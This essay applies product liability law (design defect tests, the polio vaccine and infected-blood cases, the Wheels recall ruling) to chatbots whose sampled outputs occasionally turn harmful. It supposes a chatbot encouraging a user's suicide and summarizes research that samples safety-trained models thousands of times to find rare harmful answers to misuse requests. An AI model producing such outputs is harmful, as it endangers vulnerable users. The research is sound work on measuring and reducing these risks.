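# When Rare, Random Harmful Outputs Make an AI System Defective in Design

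## What a design defect is and why language models fail at random

Product liability law determines when the maker or seller of a product must pay for injuries the product causes. In the United States, most of it is state law that judges developed case by case around physical products such as bottles, cars, construction machinery, and drugs. Injured people and bereaved families now use it to sue chatbot makers. These suits raise a difficulty that cars seldom present, because a chatbot may answer the same message well the first time and dangerously the second.

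Suppose a chatbot answers a million distressed users well, with calm replies and the number of a crisis line. It then gives one more user an answer that encourages suicide, and the user dies. The family sues, alleging a defective design. The company's engineers resend the user's message a hundred times and get a hundred good answers. Both sides have their facts right, but the engineers say that one bad answer in a million is about as safe as such a product can be, while the family says that a company with a million distressed users should have expected a bad answer.

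Whether a chatbot's design is defective depends on which legal test the court applies and on what a rate of "one in a million" measures. This assumes the court has already accepted that a chatbot is a product, which the company contested in Garcia v. Character Technologies.

### Fault, defect and the three kinds of defect

An injured person can sue a manufacturer on two main theories, negligence and strict liability. To prove negligence, the plaintiff has to show that the manufacturer failed to take reasonable care. Under strict liability, the plaintiff has to show that the product was defective and that the defect caused the injury, and the manufacturer is then liable even if it was careful. Someone who cuts a finger on a sound kitchen knife has no claim, because the knife isn't defective. A strict liability claim therefore depends mainly on what counts as a defect.

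Sharkey (2024), in *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, ties each change in products liability law to a change in technology. In the nineteenth century, an injured person could generally sue only a seller with whom they had a contract. The automobile led courts to drop that requirement and let drivers and pedestrians sue distant manufacturers for negligence. Mass production then led to strict liability, because consumers could hardly find out what had gone wrong on a manufacturer's assembly line.

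In 1965 the American Law Institute, a private body whose "Restatements" summarize the law for judges without binding them, included strict liability in section 402A of its Restatement (Second) of Torts. Under that section, reproduced in CALI's casebook chapter *Product Liability Based on Dangerous or Defective Condition*, a commercial seller is liable for physical harm to a user if the product was in a "defective condition unreasonably dangerous" to that user, even if the seller took every possible care. Sharkey notes that most product cases at the time involved manufacturing errors in individual units. Claims about bad designs and missing warnings multiplied later, and a single rule no longer suited every kind of claim. The Institute's *Restatement of the Law Third, Torts*, which dates from 1998 and supersedes section 402A, therefore sorts defects into three kinds.

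A manufacturing defect is a danger in a unit that departs from the product's intended design. A design defect is a danger that the design itself creates in every unit. Under section 2 of the Third Restatement, a design is defective when a reasonable alternative, meaning one that was feasible at acceptable cost, could have reduced the product's foreseeable risks, and leaving it out made the product not reasonably safe. The third kind of defect is failure to warn, where adequate instructions or warnings could have reduced those risks. The Supreme Court of California's *Barker v. Lull Engineering Co* (1978) gives an example of each kind, in the same order: the one soda bottle in ten thousand that explodes, an earthmoving machine without rear-view mirrors, and a telescope with poor instructions for fitting its sun filter.

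The last two kinds of defect both require foreseeability, which means that the maker could have anticipated this kind of harm or use, even if it could not have predicted the particular accident, its victim or its date.

### Two tests for a defective design

Manufacturing defects are easier to identify than design defects because a faulty unit, such as a bottle that burst, can be compared with its blueprint or with other units from the same line. As the Supreme Court of California pointed out in *Barker*, this comparison cannot reveal a design defect, since every unit matches the plans. Design defects therefore need a different standard. Under the consumer expectations test, a product is defective when it is less safe than an ordinary user would expect. Under the risk-utility test, a design is defective when its risks outweigh its benefits, usually judged against a safer alternative.

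*Barker* joined the two. Ray Barker was filling in for the regular operator of a high-lift loader on a sloping construction site. The load of lumber he was raising seemed to tip, his co-workers shouted at him to jump, and a falling piece hit him as he scrambled away. His experts said the loader needed stabilizing arms, a seat belt, a roll bar and a better lock on its leveling lever. The maker's experts answered that the arms were unnecessary on proper ground and that a seat belt would trap an operator who had to get out fast. The jury sided with the maker, ten to two. The court reversed because the trial judge had told jurors to ask whether the loader was "unreasonably dangerous for its intended use", which required an injured person to prove too much.

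The court replaced that instruction with two routes for plaintiffs. A plaintiff can prove that the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when used as intended or in a reasonably foreseeable way. Or the plaintiff can prove only that the design caused the injury, and the maker must then prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. California calls this second route the risk-benefit test, a form of the risk-utility test. The court shifted the burden to the maker because the maker holds the evidence about what a safer design would have cost. Jurors may consider how serious and how likely the danger was, whether a safer design was feasible, what it would have cost, and what it would have made worse. A low failure rate therefore helps the maker, but it is only one of several considerations.

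Outside California, the plaintiff usually has more to prove. Under the Third Restatement, the injured person has to show a reasonable alternative design, and in Texas a design claim fails without one, as CALI's excerpt from Ford v. Ledesma (2007) records. The number of states with this strict requirement is disputed. Sharkey writes that most courts use some form of the risk-utility test but that the requirement has not spread widely, while its supporters say most states follow it. The requirement could decide the chatbot case, because the family has no access to the model, the training records or other users' conversations. In California the company would have to bring that evidence, but in Texas the family would need an expert who could describe a safer chatbot.

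The Supreme Court of California later narrowed the consumer expectations test in *Soule v. General Motors Corp* (1994), where a driver's ankles broke when a wheel of her Camaro tore loose in a collision and crushed the floor upward. The court limited the test to cases where people know from everyday experience how safe a product should be, such as when a car explodes while idling at a stoplight. In those cases, the maker may not use experts to argue that the design's benefits outweighed its risks. Everyday experience doesn't cover how a car's frame should behave in an angled collision, so the jury must weigh risks and benefits in a case like *Soule*.

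The California Court of Appeal's *Harcourt v. Tesla, Inc.* (2026) shows that the choice of test can decide a case. Mallory Harcourt left her key fob in a new Tesla, and her two-year-old son climbed in, put it in gear and drove it into her. She relied only on the consumer expectations test. The trial judge said she might be right that the car was defective, but held that its many-part safety system was beyond ordinary drivers' knowledge. The appeals court affirmed the dismissal, citing an earlier refusal to apply the test to a rare side effect of a drug.

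A chatbot's maker would cite both examples, the novel machine and the rare side effect. The family would reply that nobody expects a chatbot to encourage suicide, just as nobody expects a car to explode at a red light, and that if that comparison is right, the million good answers are irrelevant. That reply is strongest when the exchange was short and plain. It is harder to say what an ordinary user expects after months of intimate conversation.

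Negligence law has long used a similar weighing. In the Second Circuit's *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947), Judge Learned Hand had to decide whether a barge owner was at fault for leaving a barge without its attendant in crowded wartime New York Harbor. The barge broke loose, a tanker's propeller made a hole in it, and it sank with its cargo of flour. The attendant had been gone for 21 hours, and if he had been aboard, he could have called on nearby tugs with pumps. Under Hand's formula, the owner is liable for omitting a precaution if B < PL, where B is the burden of the precaution, P is the probability of the accident and L is the loss if it happens. Suppose a precaution costs $100 and would remove a one-in-1,000 chance of a $500,000 loss. PL is then $500, so omitting the precaution is negligent. If the chance is one in 10,000, PL is $50 and omitting it is not negligent. Rarity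 helps the defendant only by reducing PL in proportion. For a product with millions of users, B and P must also cover the same set of uses for the comparison to be valid.

*Barker*'s second test weighs much the same factors as Hand did, and the Supreme Court of California had earlier balanced the likelihood and gravity of harm against the burden of a precaution in a negligent-design case. But Hand judged the owner's conduct by what the owner could have expected beforehand, and the plaintiff in a negligence suit has to prove fault. Under *Barker*, the jury judges the product in hindsight and the maker has the burden of proof, so a company can still lose even if it did everything a careful company would have done. The Third Restatement's test is closer to Hand's because it counts only foreseeable risks.

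### Why the same message can get a safe answer and an unsafe one

A language model is a program that takes in text and computes the probability that each possible token (a word or piece of a word) comes next. Those probabilities depend on the model's weights, the many numbers set during training. To write a reply, the software draws one token at random according to the probabilities, adds it to the text, runs the model again and repeats. This random drawing is called sampling, and *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, from the AI company Thinking Machines, gives it as the reason ChatGPT can answer the same question differently each time.

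The model gives each token i a score z_i, and the probability of drawing that token is e^(z_i/T) divided by the sum of e^(z_j/T) over all tokens j. T is the "temperature", a setting the company chooses. A low temperature concentrates the probability on the top few tokens, and a high one spreads it out. The formula gives every token a probability above zero, though a company can have the software discard the least likely ones.

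A language model might have a 99.99% chance of opening its reply to a distressed user with concern, and a 0.01% chance of opening by agreeing that things are hopeless. Because every later token depends on the text so far, the rest of the reply may follow from a hopeless opening. Safety training lowers the probability of such replies but does not usually eliminate it.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, measured this directly. They took 313 harmful requests from a standard benchmark, with no trick wording to get around safeguards. One asked how to write a deceptive email that gets people to reveal their banking details. They put the requests to five openly available, safety-trained models. For each request, they first collected a single "greedy" answer (the software always takes the most probable token), then sampled 10,000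 answers with the settings unchanged. A second model judged which answers were harmful.

| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

These are small models with no outside filters, and the requests came from would-be wrongdoers rather than people in distress, so the percentages do not carry over to a commercial chatbot. Judging errors are unlikely to explain most of the effect in the models at the top of the table. If the judge wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, that alone would mark nearly two thirds of the requests, and Olmo-3-7B could hardly have scored as low as 17.9%. Angell and colleagues also found that innocent rewordings of a request could change the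 probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude, so a clean result for one phrasing is weak evidence about another.

A company can try to remove the randomness by setting the temperature to zero, which makes the software always take the top token. Even then, Thinking Machines observes, commercial services do not give perfectly repeatable answers. A 2025 conference paper, *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, traces this variation to the number and type of chips and to how many requests they process together, because tiny rounding differences early in an answer can grow into a different answer. Even a perfectly repeatable model could be unsafe, since it would respond to the same exact message in the same way every time, and the greedy column of the table shows that for some messages it would always fail.

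### One bad unit or a bad design

At any one time, every copy of a given version of a chatbot has the same weights, so the user who died had the same product as everyone else. An engineer who examines that copy will find no flaw that the others lack. The fatal answer therefore differs from the exploding bottle, which was one bad item among a million good ones. The bottle had a flaw that a better inspection might have caught before it burst, whereas the chatbot's answer did not exist until the software sampled it.

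The family's lawyer might argue that the answer itself is the unit. In Ford v. Ledesma, the truck case that CALI excerpts, the Supreme Court of Texas threw out a $215,380 verdict because the trial judge had not asked jurors whether the truck departed from Ford's "specifications or planned output". A company that publishes rules for how its chatbot should behave has, in a sense, planned its output, and an answer that encourages suicide departs from that plan. But the Texas court was talking about trucks coming off a line. The company would say that its design includes random sampling, so the answer came from a product working as built. That reply ought to worry the company, because it amounts to saying that the danger is part of the design.

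Design defect is the better fit, though an imperfect one. An earthmover without mirrors lacks them on every machine and every shift, and anyone can see what to add. The chatbot's danger is in every copy too, but as a small probability, and nobody can point to the weight responsible. A safer alternative would seldom abolish the failure. It might take the rate from one in a million to one in ten million, perhaps at the price of more over-refusal, which is a safeguard's blocking or interrupting of harmless requests. (A safeguard here means any training, filter, monitor or interruption meant to prevent harmful outputs.)

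Chance also plays a part in ordinary design cases. Barker's loader did not drop its load on every lift, and a badly placed fuel tank explodes only in a crash. In those cases, the slope or the collision determines who gets hurt. A chatbot, however, can fail one of two people who typed the same words in the same circumstances. The danger still comes from the design, because both people faced the same risk, and the company set that risk when it chose the weights, the temperature and the filters. The family has to argue that the risk was too large. The company will answer with the imperfection defense, that no model is perfect. Some courts would let a jury infer a defect from the malfunction alone. Both points matter in Gavalas v. Google.

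### Counting failures

A failure rate is the share of replies, conversations, users or (for cars) miles in which a system fails, and we need to know which of these it counts before we can call it too high. Suppose one in a million of a chatbot's replies is dangerous. If a conversation has 50 replies, about one conversation in 20,000 contains a dangerous one. If a user has 200 such conversations a year, about one user in 100 gets a dangerous reply within the year. The yearly rate per user is then ten thousand times the rate per reply, for the same chatbot. These figures assume that failures are independent, but within a conversation they probably are not, since each reply builds on the ones before. If failures cluster in a few long conversations, fewer users get a dangerous reply, but those who do get several.

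The failure rate also depends on which conversations are counted. Suppose one conversation in 1,000 involves a person in distress, and all the disastrous failures happen in those conversations. Then one failure per million conversations overall is one per 1,000 among the people who most need a good answer.

If each of N conversations fails independently with probability p, the expected number of failures is N × p, and the chance of at least one is 1 − (1 − p)^N. If p is one in a million and N is one million, the expected number of failures is 1, but there is a 37% chance of none, a 63% chance of at least one, and about a 26% chance of two or more. In a footnote, Angell and colleagues treat the chance of at least one failure as roughly equal to N × p. This approximation is accurate only when N × p is well below 1.

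Now let N be one billion. The expected number of failures is 1,000, and the chance of having none is practically zero. Under the same assumptions, the count will almost always fall between 900 and 1,100, so the total is largely predictable even though each failure is random. A billion is a realistic number, since people query language models billions of times a day.

The formulas also show how little the company in the opening case knows about its own failure rate. One observed failure in about a million conversations is statistically compatible with a true rate anywhere from about one in 40 million to one in 180,000, assuming somebody noticed every failure. The engineers' hundred good replays prove even less. HealthDay's *Chatbots Do Well Responding to Low and High Risk Suicide Questions* (2025) reports that researchers led by Ryan McBain of RAND, a research organization, asked ChatGPT,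 Claude and Gemini 30 questions about suicide, 100 times each. Repeating the questions was the right idea, but a hundred tries at one question have about a 90% chance of missing a failure that occurs once in 1,000 answers.

In practice p differs from one message to the next. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) give each query its own probability p_i of producing the bad behavior. The chance of at least one failure is then 1 − ∏(1 − p_i), where 1 − p_i is the chance that a query does not produce the behavior, and the expected number of failures is the sum of the p_i. They found that much of the risk often sits in the few queries with the highest probabilities. An average of one in a million may mean that every conversation carries the same tiny risk, or that one in 10,000 carries a risk of one in 100 and the rest carry none. In the second case,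 a company has a much better idea of where to put a safeguard.

In *Operational Agency*, Mukherjee and Chang (2026) warn that the autonomy of AI systems obscures the foreseeability on which older legal doctrines depend. The problem looks smaller for random failures of a known kind, because a company can estimate how many conversations will go wrong even though nobody can say which ones. Jones and colleagues, most of them at the AI company Anthropic, used 900 test queries to forecast the highest risk among 90,000 queries, and in tests of dangerous misuse 86% of the forecasts came within a factor of ten. Angell and colleagues altered a model so that it produced harmful answers more often, sampled from the altered version, and weighted each answer by how likely the original model was to have given it. About 500 samples were then enough to estimate a probability near one in 10,000. Both methods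 need a definition of the failure in advance. Forecasting from a test set also needs test messages that resemble what users type, so a company that tests single questions about chemicals learns very little about a lonely person's conversation that continues for weeks.

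## Polio vaccine and infected blood: rare harms that could not be avoided

In the 1960s, the makers of oral polio vaccine knew that it would give a few people polio, and roughly how many, but nobody could identify them beforehand. British blood services later faced a similar problem with hepatitis in donated blood. Courts reached conflicting conclusions about these risks. American judges held that a company may sell a useful product with an unavoidable danger if it warns people properly, while an English judge held that patients were entitled to clean blood even if nobody could have supplied it.

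### One case per million doses

Albert Sabin's oral vaccine contains live polio virus, weakened so that it immunizes people without making them ill. Very rarely, the virus regains its strength. In March 1963 Glynn Davis, a healthy 39-year-old, paid 25 cents for a dose at a mass immunization clinic in West Yellowstone, Montana. Within a month he had symptoms of polio, and five years later he was still paralyzed from the waist down.

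Davis had taken type III, one of the vaccine's three types. Six months earlier, the US Surgeon General had put its risk at less than one case of polio per million doses. Most of the cases were in adults, so the Surgeon General's committee recommended giving type III only to children in mass campaigns. The local organizers included adults anyway. A salesman from the maker, Wyeth Laboratories, managed the campaign, whose posters urged people to "KO Polio". He told the medical society about the Surgeon General's finding, and Wyeth packed a leaflet about it with each bottle of 100 doses. The pharmacist who ran the West Yellowstone clinic didn't read the leaflet, and neither did Davis.

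In *Davis v. Wyeth Laboratories*, a jury found for Wyeth, but the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ordered a new trial (Merrill, 1968). Davis could not claim a manufacturing defect, because his dose was exactly what Wyeth meant to make. Comment k, a note that the American Law Institute had attached to section 402A of its Restatement, was an obstacle to claiming that the design was defective.

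Comment k covers "unavoidably unsafe products", which nobody knows how to make safe for their ordinary use. The Institute's example was the rabies vaccine, which often had serious side effects but prevented a fatal disease. Such a product is not defective if the maker prepares it properly and supplies proper directions and warnings. Merrill agreed that Sabin's vaccine qualified. Wyeth therefore did nothing wrong by selling a vaccine that would paralyze a few people, but comment k protected it only if it warned the people who took the vaccine, and nobody had warned Davis.

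Merrill rejected Wyeth's "purely statistical" argument that a risk below one in a million was too small to need a warning. He held that a maker has to warn when the severity and probability of the harm, weighed against the product's purpose, leave the user with a real choice. Paralysis is severe, and the benefit to Davis was small. Officials expected only about 0.9 natural cases of polio per million people over 20 in 1962, so Merrill concluded that Davis ran about the same risk with the vaccine as without it.

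Friedman criticizes this comparison in *Can Judges be Criminally Negligent?*, and it does set one year's risk of polio against a vaccine that protects for many years. If the natural rate of 0.9 in a million per year had held for 30 years, an unvaccinated adult would have faced a risk of about 27 in a million. Other errors made the vaccine look better for Davis than it was. Its risk figure averaged adults with children, who were in almost no danger from it, and Davis lived where polio was very rare. Overall, the vaccine was probably a better choice than Merrill thought, but the ruling rests on the fact that Davis never got to make that choice.

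### A risk nobody could assign to a person

Anita Reyes was eight months old when a nurse at a county clinic in Mission, Texas, gave her two drops of Wyeth's polio vaccine in May 1970. About two weeks later she had polio, which paralyzed her from the waist down and withered her left arm. The nurse had read the warnings in Wyeth's leaflet, but the clinic did not pass them on to parents. Anita's mother, whose main language was Spanish, had signed a form that released the state from liability but did not mention any danger. A jury awarded $200,000.

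Writing for the Fifth Circuit in *Reyes v. Wyeth Laboratories* (1974), Wisdom upheld the award. He held that the vaccine was not so dangerous that nobody should sell it. Reported polio cases in the United States had fallen from 57,879 in 1952 to 33, including Anita's, in 1970, mostly because of the vaccines. But he found that Wyeth had sold the vaccine without enough safeguards, because Anita's parents had received neither a warning they could understand nor a doctor's judgment about their own child. In the terms of the later Restatement, the design passed a risk-utility test, but the company was liable for failure to warn.

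Texas courts had excused makers from warning about rare allergies, which arise from one person's unusual body. Judge Wisdom thought polio vaccine was different because the cases seemed to come from the virus reverting to its dangerous form, so every child without natural immunity faced the same small risk. He called this risk "foreseeable statistically, although unknowable individually", which also fairly describes the risk from sampling in a language model.

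A warning is useful only if the person can act on it. Anita's parents could have asked for Jonas Salk's older killed-virus vaccine, either instead of the oral live-virus one or before it. Salk's vaccine was safer for the child who received it, but that did not make the live one defective in design. Salk's needed injections and boosters, and it did not immunize the intestine, so a vaccinated child could still pass the virus on. Wisdom used Salk's vaccine to show that parents had a real choice. He did not treat it as proof that Wyeth should have made a different vaccine.

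The American Academy of Pediatrics told the court that warnings would frighten and confuse people. An association of state epidemiologists argued that no warning was necessary once experts had decided that everyone should have the vaccine. Wisdom replied that people have a right to choose their own risks unless a doctor has weighed those risks for them individually. He added that Wyeth could predict these injuries and raise its prices to cover them. That argument goes further than he needed, because it would make the company pay even when it had warned. Merrill had declined to go that far in *Davis* because it would have turned drug makers into insurers of everyone their products hurt.

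### How Congress took over the vaccine cases

The rulings angered critics such as the Cato Institute, whose *Vaccines and Product Liability* accused a few judges of endangering public health to help a few badly injured plaintiffs. According to Virology Blog's *Poliovirus vaccine litigation*, the oral vaccine caused five to ten cases of polio a year in the United States over 37 years, or about 185 to 370 in all. Meanwhile, lawsuits over the vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough had driven most of its American makers out of the market.

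Congress responded in 1986 with the National Childhood Vaccine Injury Act. An injured person now files first with a special "Vaccine Court", which can pay compensation without proof of fault or defect from a fund financed by a tax on each dose. The person can sue the maker only after that court's final judgment, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The National Childhood Vaccine Injury Act and Preemption*. Even then, the maker is not liable for "unavoidable" side effects of a properly prepared vaccine that came with proper directions and warnings, a rule worded much like comment k. The act also removes makers' duty to warn patients directly, which was the core of *Davis* and *Reyes*. Instead, whoever gives a listed vaccine must first hand over a written statement of its risks, according to the CDC, the federal public health agency.

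The word "unavoidable" then led to a lawsuit, Bruesewitz v. Wyeth. Hannah Bruesewitz had seizures as a baby after a dose of the whooping cough vaccine, and her parents argued that Wyeth could have sold a safer version. Respectful Insolence's *Taking a vaccine injury case to the Supreme Court* (2010) reports that an appeals court threw out all design-defect claims. Although Wyeth had won, it urged the Supreme Court to take the case and settle the law.

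In 2011 the Supreme Court ruled six to two for Wyeth. Justice Antonin Scalia reasoned that a different vaccine could nearly always have avoided a given side effect. He thought that if families could argue about alternative designs, no side effect would count as unavoidable and the act would protect no manufacturer. He therefore read "unavoidable" to mean unavoidable given the design the maker had chosen. Justice Sonia Sotomayor dissented, arguing that the ruling left nobody to make companies improve an outdated vaccine.

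Their disagreement applies directly to chatbots. Every random failure is unavoidable if a court takes the weights, temperature and filters as given, but many are avoidable if the company can change them. Congress could take a vaccine's design as given because a federal agency licensed the design and a public fund paid the injured. Chatbot users have no such fund, so a court that took a chatbot's design as given would leave the injured person with the loss.

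### Infected blood and the non-standard product

Under a 1985 European directive, which Britain adopted in its Consumer Protection Act 1987, a product is defective if it is less safe than "a person is entitled to expect", and the court has to consider every relevant circumstance. The High Court applied that test in *A and others v National Blood Authority and another* (2001), a case brought by 114 people who caught hepatitis C from transfusions in England and Wales after the act took effect in March 1988. The virus was in an estimated 1% to 3% of donated blood, a rate at least 10,000 times that of harm from the polio vaccine.

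Doctors had known since the 1970s that transfusions were spreading an unidentified form of hepatitis. The American company Chiron identified the virus in 1988, details of a first test came out in 1989, and British screening began in September 1991, after which such infections almost disappeared. The claimants did not allege that anyone had been careless. The Authority argued that the public could expect reasonable precautions but not perfectly clean blood, because the risk was familiar to doctors and impossible to remove, hospitals needed the blood, and it had no choice but to supply it.

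Mr Justice Burton rejected the argument. The directive's purpose was to spare injured people from proving fault, and he thought that asking what a producer could have done would reintroduce the question of fault. He had just heard some 20 days of evidence on which tests a blood service should have used and when. The directive's history supported his reading, because its drafters had rejected a proposal to borrow comment k and had given producers a separate, much narrower defense for defects that science could not yet discover. Burton held that a producer who keeps supplying a product once a danger is known does so at its own risk, even if it cannot tell which units are bad.

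The High Court also had to decide what to compare an infected bag with. Burton called a product "standard" if it turns out as its producer intends, and "non-standard" if it is less safe than that norm and the difference causes the harm. The patients said that 99 bags in 100 were clean and theirs were not. The Authority said that all the bags were alike, since each came from a human donor and carried the same risk until somebody used it. Burton found this "very philosophical" and pointed out that a tire company could make the same argument if an occasional weakness in the rubber ruined one tire in a million. The patient receives one bag, and its safety doesn't depend on the other 99. Burton thought it made no difference whether an American lawyer would call this a manufacturing defect or a design defect.

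Burton drew on two rulings from elsewhere in Europe. Germany's highest civil court found a mineral water bottle defective after it exploded from a hairline crack that seven inspections had missed. An Amsterdam court held that the public was entitled to expect blood free of HIV, although the supplier put the remaining risk at one in a million. The patient still lost, because the court allowed the defense for undiscoverable defects. Burton would have refused that defense, since the supplier knew the risk existed.

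Under his ruling, a known danger can still be acceptable if the public knows about it and accepts it, as with alcohol or a drug's published side effects, but nobody had told the public about the blood. Some of the infections could also have been avoided. Before the virus had a name, a blood service could test donors for a liver enzyme that often rises in people with hepatitis. The test missed some infections and ruled out some healthy donors, but Germany had used it since 1965. The High Court found that the Authority could have materially reduced the infections and had not, so the Authority would have lost even if the law took avoidability into account.

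Most American states, by contrast, had given blood suppliers immunity. Their legislatures passed "blood-shield" statutes in response to a 1970 decision in which the Supreme Court of Illinois held a supplier strictly liable for blood with hepatitis. Britain had no such statute. Mondaq's *Hepatitis C Judgment* (2001) put the compensation at more than £6 million. The government did not appeal because, as Lord Hunt told Parliament (Hansard, 2001), it did not want to prolong the claimants' uncertainty.

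### The retreat in two hip cases

English judges later moved away from Burton's reasoning. Anthony Wilkes had an artificial hip fitted in January 2007, and one of its metal components fractured. In *Wilkes v Depuy International Ltd*, Hickinbottom (2016) held that the hip was not defective. *Product liability revisited* (McAdams, 2017) summarizes the ruling as saying that safety is relative and that a court has to weigh a product's potential benefits against its risks. Hickinbottom also accepted that the ease of avoiding a risk could matter, and he declined to start by sorting products into standard and non-standard.

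Lawyers for producers were pleased with the *Wilkes* decision. Crown Office Chambers' *Wilkes v DePuy International Limited* (2016), from the chambers of DePuy's own barrister, called it "seminal". DAC Beachcroft's *The Consumer Protection Act revisited*, from the firm that had defended the Blood Authority, predicted that all manufacturers would welcome it. But *Wilkes* is vaguer than the ruling it displaced. *One Step Forward and Two Steps Back in Product Liability* (2017) criticises it for giving little guidance on when a product is defective, and a company trying to work out an acceptable failure rate would learn almost nothing from it.

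Gee v DePuy, decided in 2018, came closer to setting out a method. A group of patients with DePuy's metal-on-metal hips blamed metal debris from the joints for damaging the surrounding tissue. The judge, Andrews, treated avoidability, cost and the balance of risk and benefit as circumstances that a court may consider. According to Mondaq's *England Wales High Court judgment in metal on metal hip group litigation*, the patients had to show an "abnormal risk" of damage. They lost because the evidence did not establish that DePuy's hips were materially more likely to fail within ten years than the comparison hips.

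The blood ruling may survive on its own facts. Neither hip case turned on a unit that departed from the maker's design, as an infected bag departs from a clean one. All three decisions also came from single judges of the same court, who cannot overrule one another. Burton's view that avoidability never matters is clearly in retreat, but his answer about the one bad bag in 100 is harder to dismiss, and a chatbot plaintiff would want that part. (The European Union's newer directive still asks what safety a person is entitled to expect.)

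### What a warning would have to do for a chatbot

American courts have applied comment k mainly to drugs, vaccines and medical devices, and a chatbot company would struggle to extend it to its own product. Wyeth grew its vaccine from a seed virus that Sabin supplied, and the government tested every lot. Wyeth could not reduce the risk and still have the same vaccine. A chatbot company can lower its failure rate with better safeguards, so under comment k only the failures that remain after every reasonable improvement are unavoidable. To claim the protection, the company would have to show that it had made those improvements, which is most of what it would have to show under a risk-utility test anyway.

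The company would also need an adequate warning. Merrill required full disclosure of "the existence and extent of the risk". A line under the text box saying that the chatbot can make mistakes discloses neither the existence nor the extent of a suicide risk, because readers will think of errors such as wrong dates and bad arithmetic. A better warning would name the danger and state its rate, including the unit. Some companies could probably estimate that rate.

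Even an excellent warning would miss many of the people who need it. Wisdom had in mind a parent at a clinic who decides before the dose is given. The chatbot user at greatest risk may be a child, or an adult who accepted the terms months ago and is now in crisis. No doctor has judged that the product suits that person. The Surgeon General's committee offers a better model than the leaflet. When it learned that type III's risk fell mostly on adults, it recommended that mass campaigns give that vaccine only to children. If a company finds that its chatbot's worst failures come in long conversations with distressed users, the equivalent is to change how the chatbot handles those conversations.

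### Whether a bad answer is like a bad bag

The blood ruling fits a language model well. One process produces every answer, nearly all the answers are what the company intended, and a few are dangerous, but nobody can predict which ones. A company that says every copy of its model carries the same tiny risk is making the Blood Authority's argument, which Burton answered with his tire example. On his reasoning, the million good answers in the opening case of the family and the chatbot would not help the company.

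The comparison has weak points, though. An infected bag of blood, like the exploding bottle, was dangerous before anyone used it, but a chatbot's answer is not. A court might decide that the product is the software rather than each answer. Every copy would then be a standard product, and the judge would compare it with rival chatbots. Bad answers are also harder to identify than infected blood. A laboratory can determine whether blood contains a virus, but a bleak reply about the pointlessness of life may be fine for a novelist and dangerous for a suicidal teenager.

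The public's knowledge that chatbots make mistakes seems to me a weak further defence for the company. It does distinguish chatbot users from transfusion patients, who knew nothing about hepatitis, but the High Court asked what risks people accept and should accept, as well as what they know. Users put up with invented citations, but few would accept a chatbot that occasionally encourages suicide. A judge who follows Burton may also set the standard higher than the public's actual expectations.

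*Gee* would favor the company more, since a chatbot no worse than its rivals would probably pass. The family would also struggle to prove that a chatbot was worse. Suppose one chatbot fails once per million conversations and another fails twice. Someone would have to review about 12 million conversations with each before the expected gap reached two standard deviations, a common threshold for ruling out chance. Only the companies hold records on that scale. And if every company has neglected the same safeguard, their failure rates will look alike, and comparing them won't show how safe a chatbot could be.

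## Wheels and robotaxis: how many failures make a vehicle defective

The judges in the vaccine and blood cases had to decide who should bear the loss after people were injured. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety in the United States, instead has to decide whether a whole line of vehicles needs a repair, if possible before anyone else gets hurt. It therefore needs a rule about how many failures are too many, and American law got one from a dispute over truck wheels.

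### The truck wheels

General Motors (GM) sold about 200,000 pickup trucks with an optional three-piece wheel in the 1960 to 1965 model years. Some of these wheels broke suddenly. In 1968 the consumer advocate Ralph Nader told the agency that later became NHTSA about an accident that injured someone. GM found 53 failures in its records and blamed owners for overloading their trucks with heavy campers. In 1970 the agency ordered GM to notify owners of a defect. GM refused, and the dispute reached the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, in *United States of America v. General Motors Corporation* (1975), usually called *Wheels*.

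A 1966 act of Congress requires manufacturers to tell buyers about any defect that affects safety, and amendments in 1974 added free repairs. Anyone already injured still has to sue for compensation. Because the act covers defects in "performance", the government can prove a defect from the record of failures alone, without finding a flaw in the metal. In its case against GM, the government had sworn statements from 160 owners reporting 436 broken wheels. A statistician projected that the total would have been 1,503 if the government had contacted every owner it knew had reported a failure. GM had installed about 810,000 of the wheels, so the reported failures come to about one wheel in 1,900 and the projected failures to about one in 540.

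The trial judge ruled that a large number of failures proved a defect, whatever had caused them. GM argued that only failures on properly loaded trucks should count. Judge Leventhal, writing for the D.C. Circuit, rejected both positions and held that a part is defective if it has "a significant number of failures in normal operation". Normal operation includes the mistreatment that a manufacturer should expect from owners ("ordinary abuse"), but failures from age and wear don't count. For a part that should last as long as the truck, the government has to prove only the number of failures. The manufacturer can then defend itself by proving that owners abused the part in unforeseeable ways ("gross abuse").

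GM could not easily argue that overloading was unforeseeable. Its lawyer had told the agency that "everybody knows that trucks are overloaded on occasion". A plate on each truck gave a maximum weight of 7,500 pounds, although the real limit with these wheels was between 5,500 and 6,700. A 1965 Chevrolet brochure showed one of the trucks carrying a large camper and towing a motorboat. But some owners had gone well over the limit on the plate, including one whose loaded truck weighed 9,700 pounds, so the court sent the case back for a trial on gross abuse.

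### What "significant" means

In a footnote, Leventhal defined a "significant" number of failures as "non-de minimis", meaning more than trivial, but gave no figure. Whether a number is significant depends on how often the part fails, how often comparable parts fail, and how important the part is to driving safely. He added that the failures will not normally amount to a substantial percentage of the parts produced.

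Fewer failures are therefore enough for a wheel than for a glovebox latch, because a wheel failure is more dangerous. The government must also show that the defect creates an unreasonable risk of accident, death or injury, which GM did not dispute. Leventhal took "unreasonable" to call for a commonsense balance of safety against cost, so manufacturers don't have to build brakes that never need relining. This resembles a risk-utility test, but the government did not have to propose a better wheel design, as an injured person suing in Texas would.

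The rule suits random failures because it doesn't require anyone to explain them. A regulator applying it to a chatbot would count the dangerous answers and consider how much harm they could do, without having to identify the weights that produced them. It would be up to the company to prove gross misuse.

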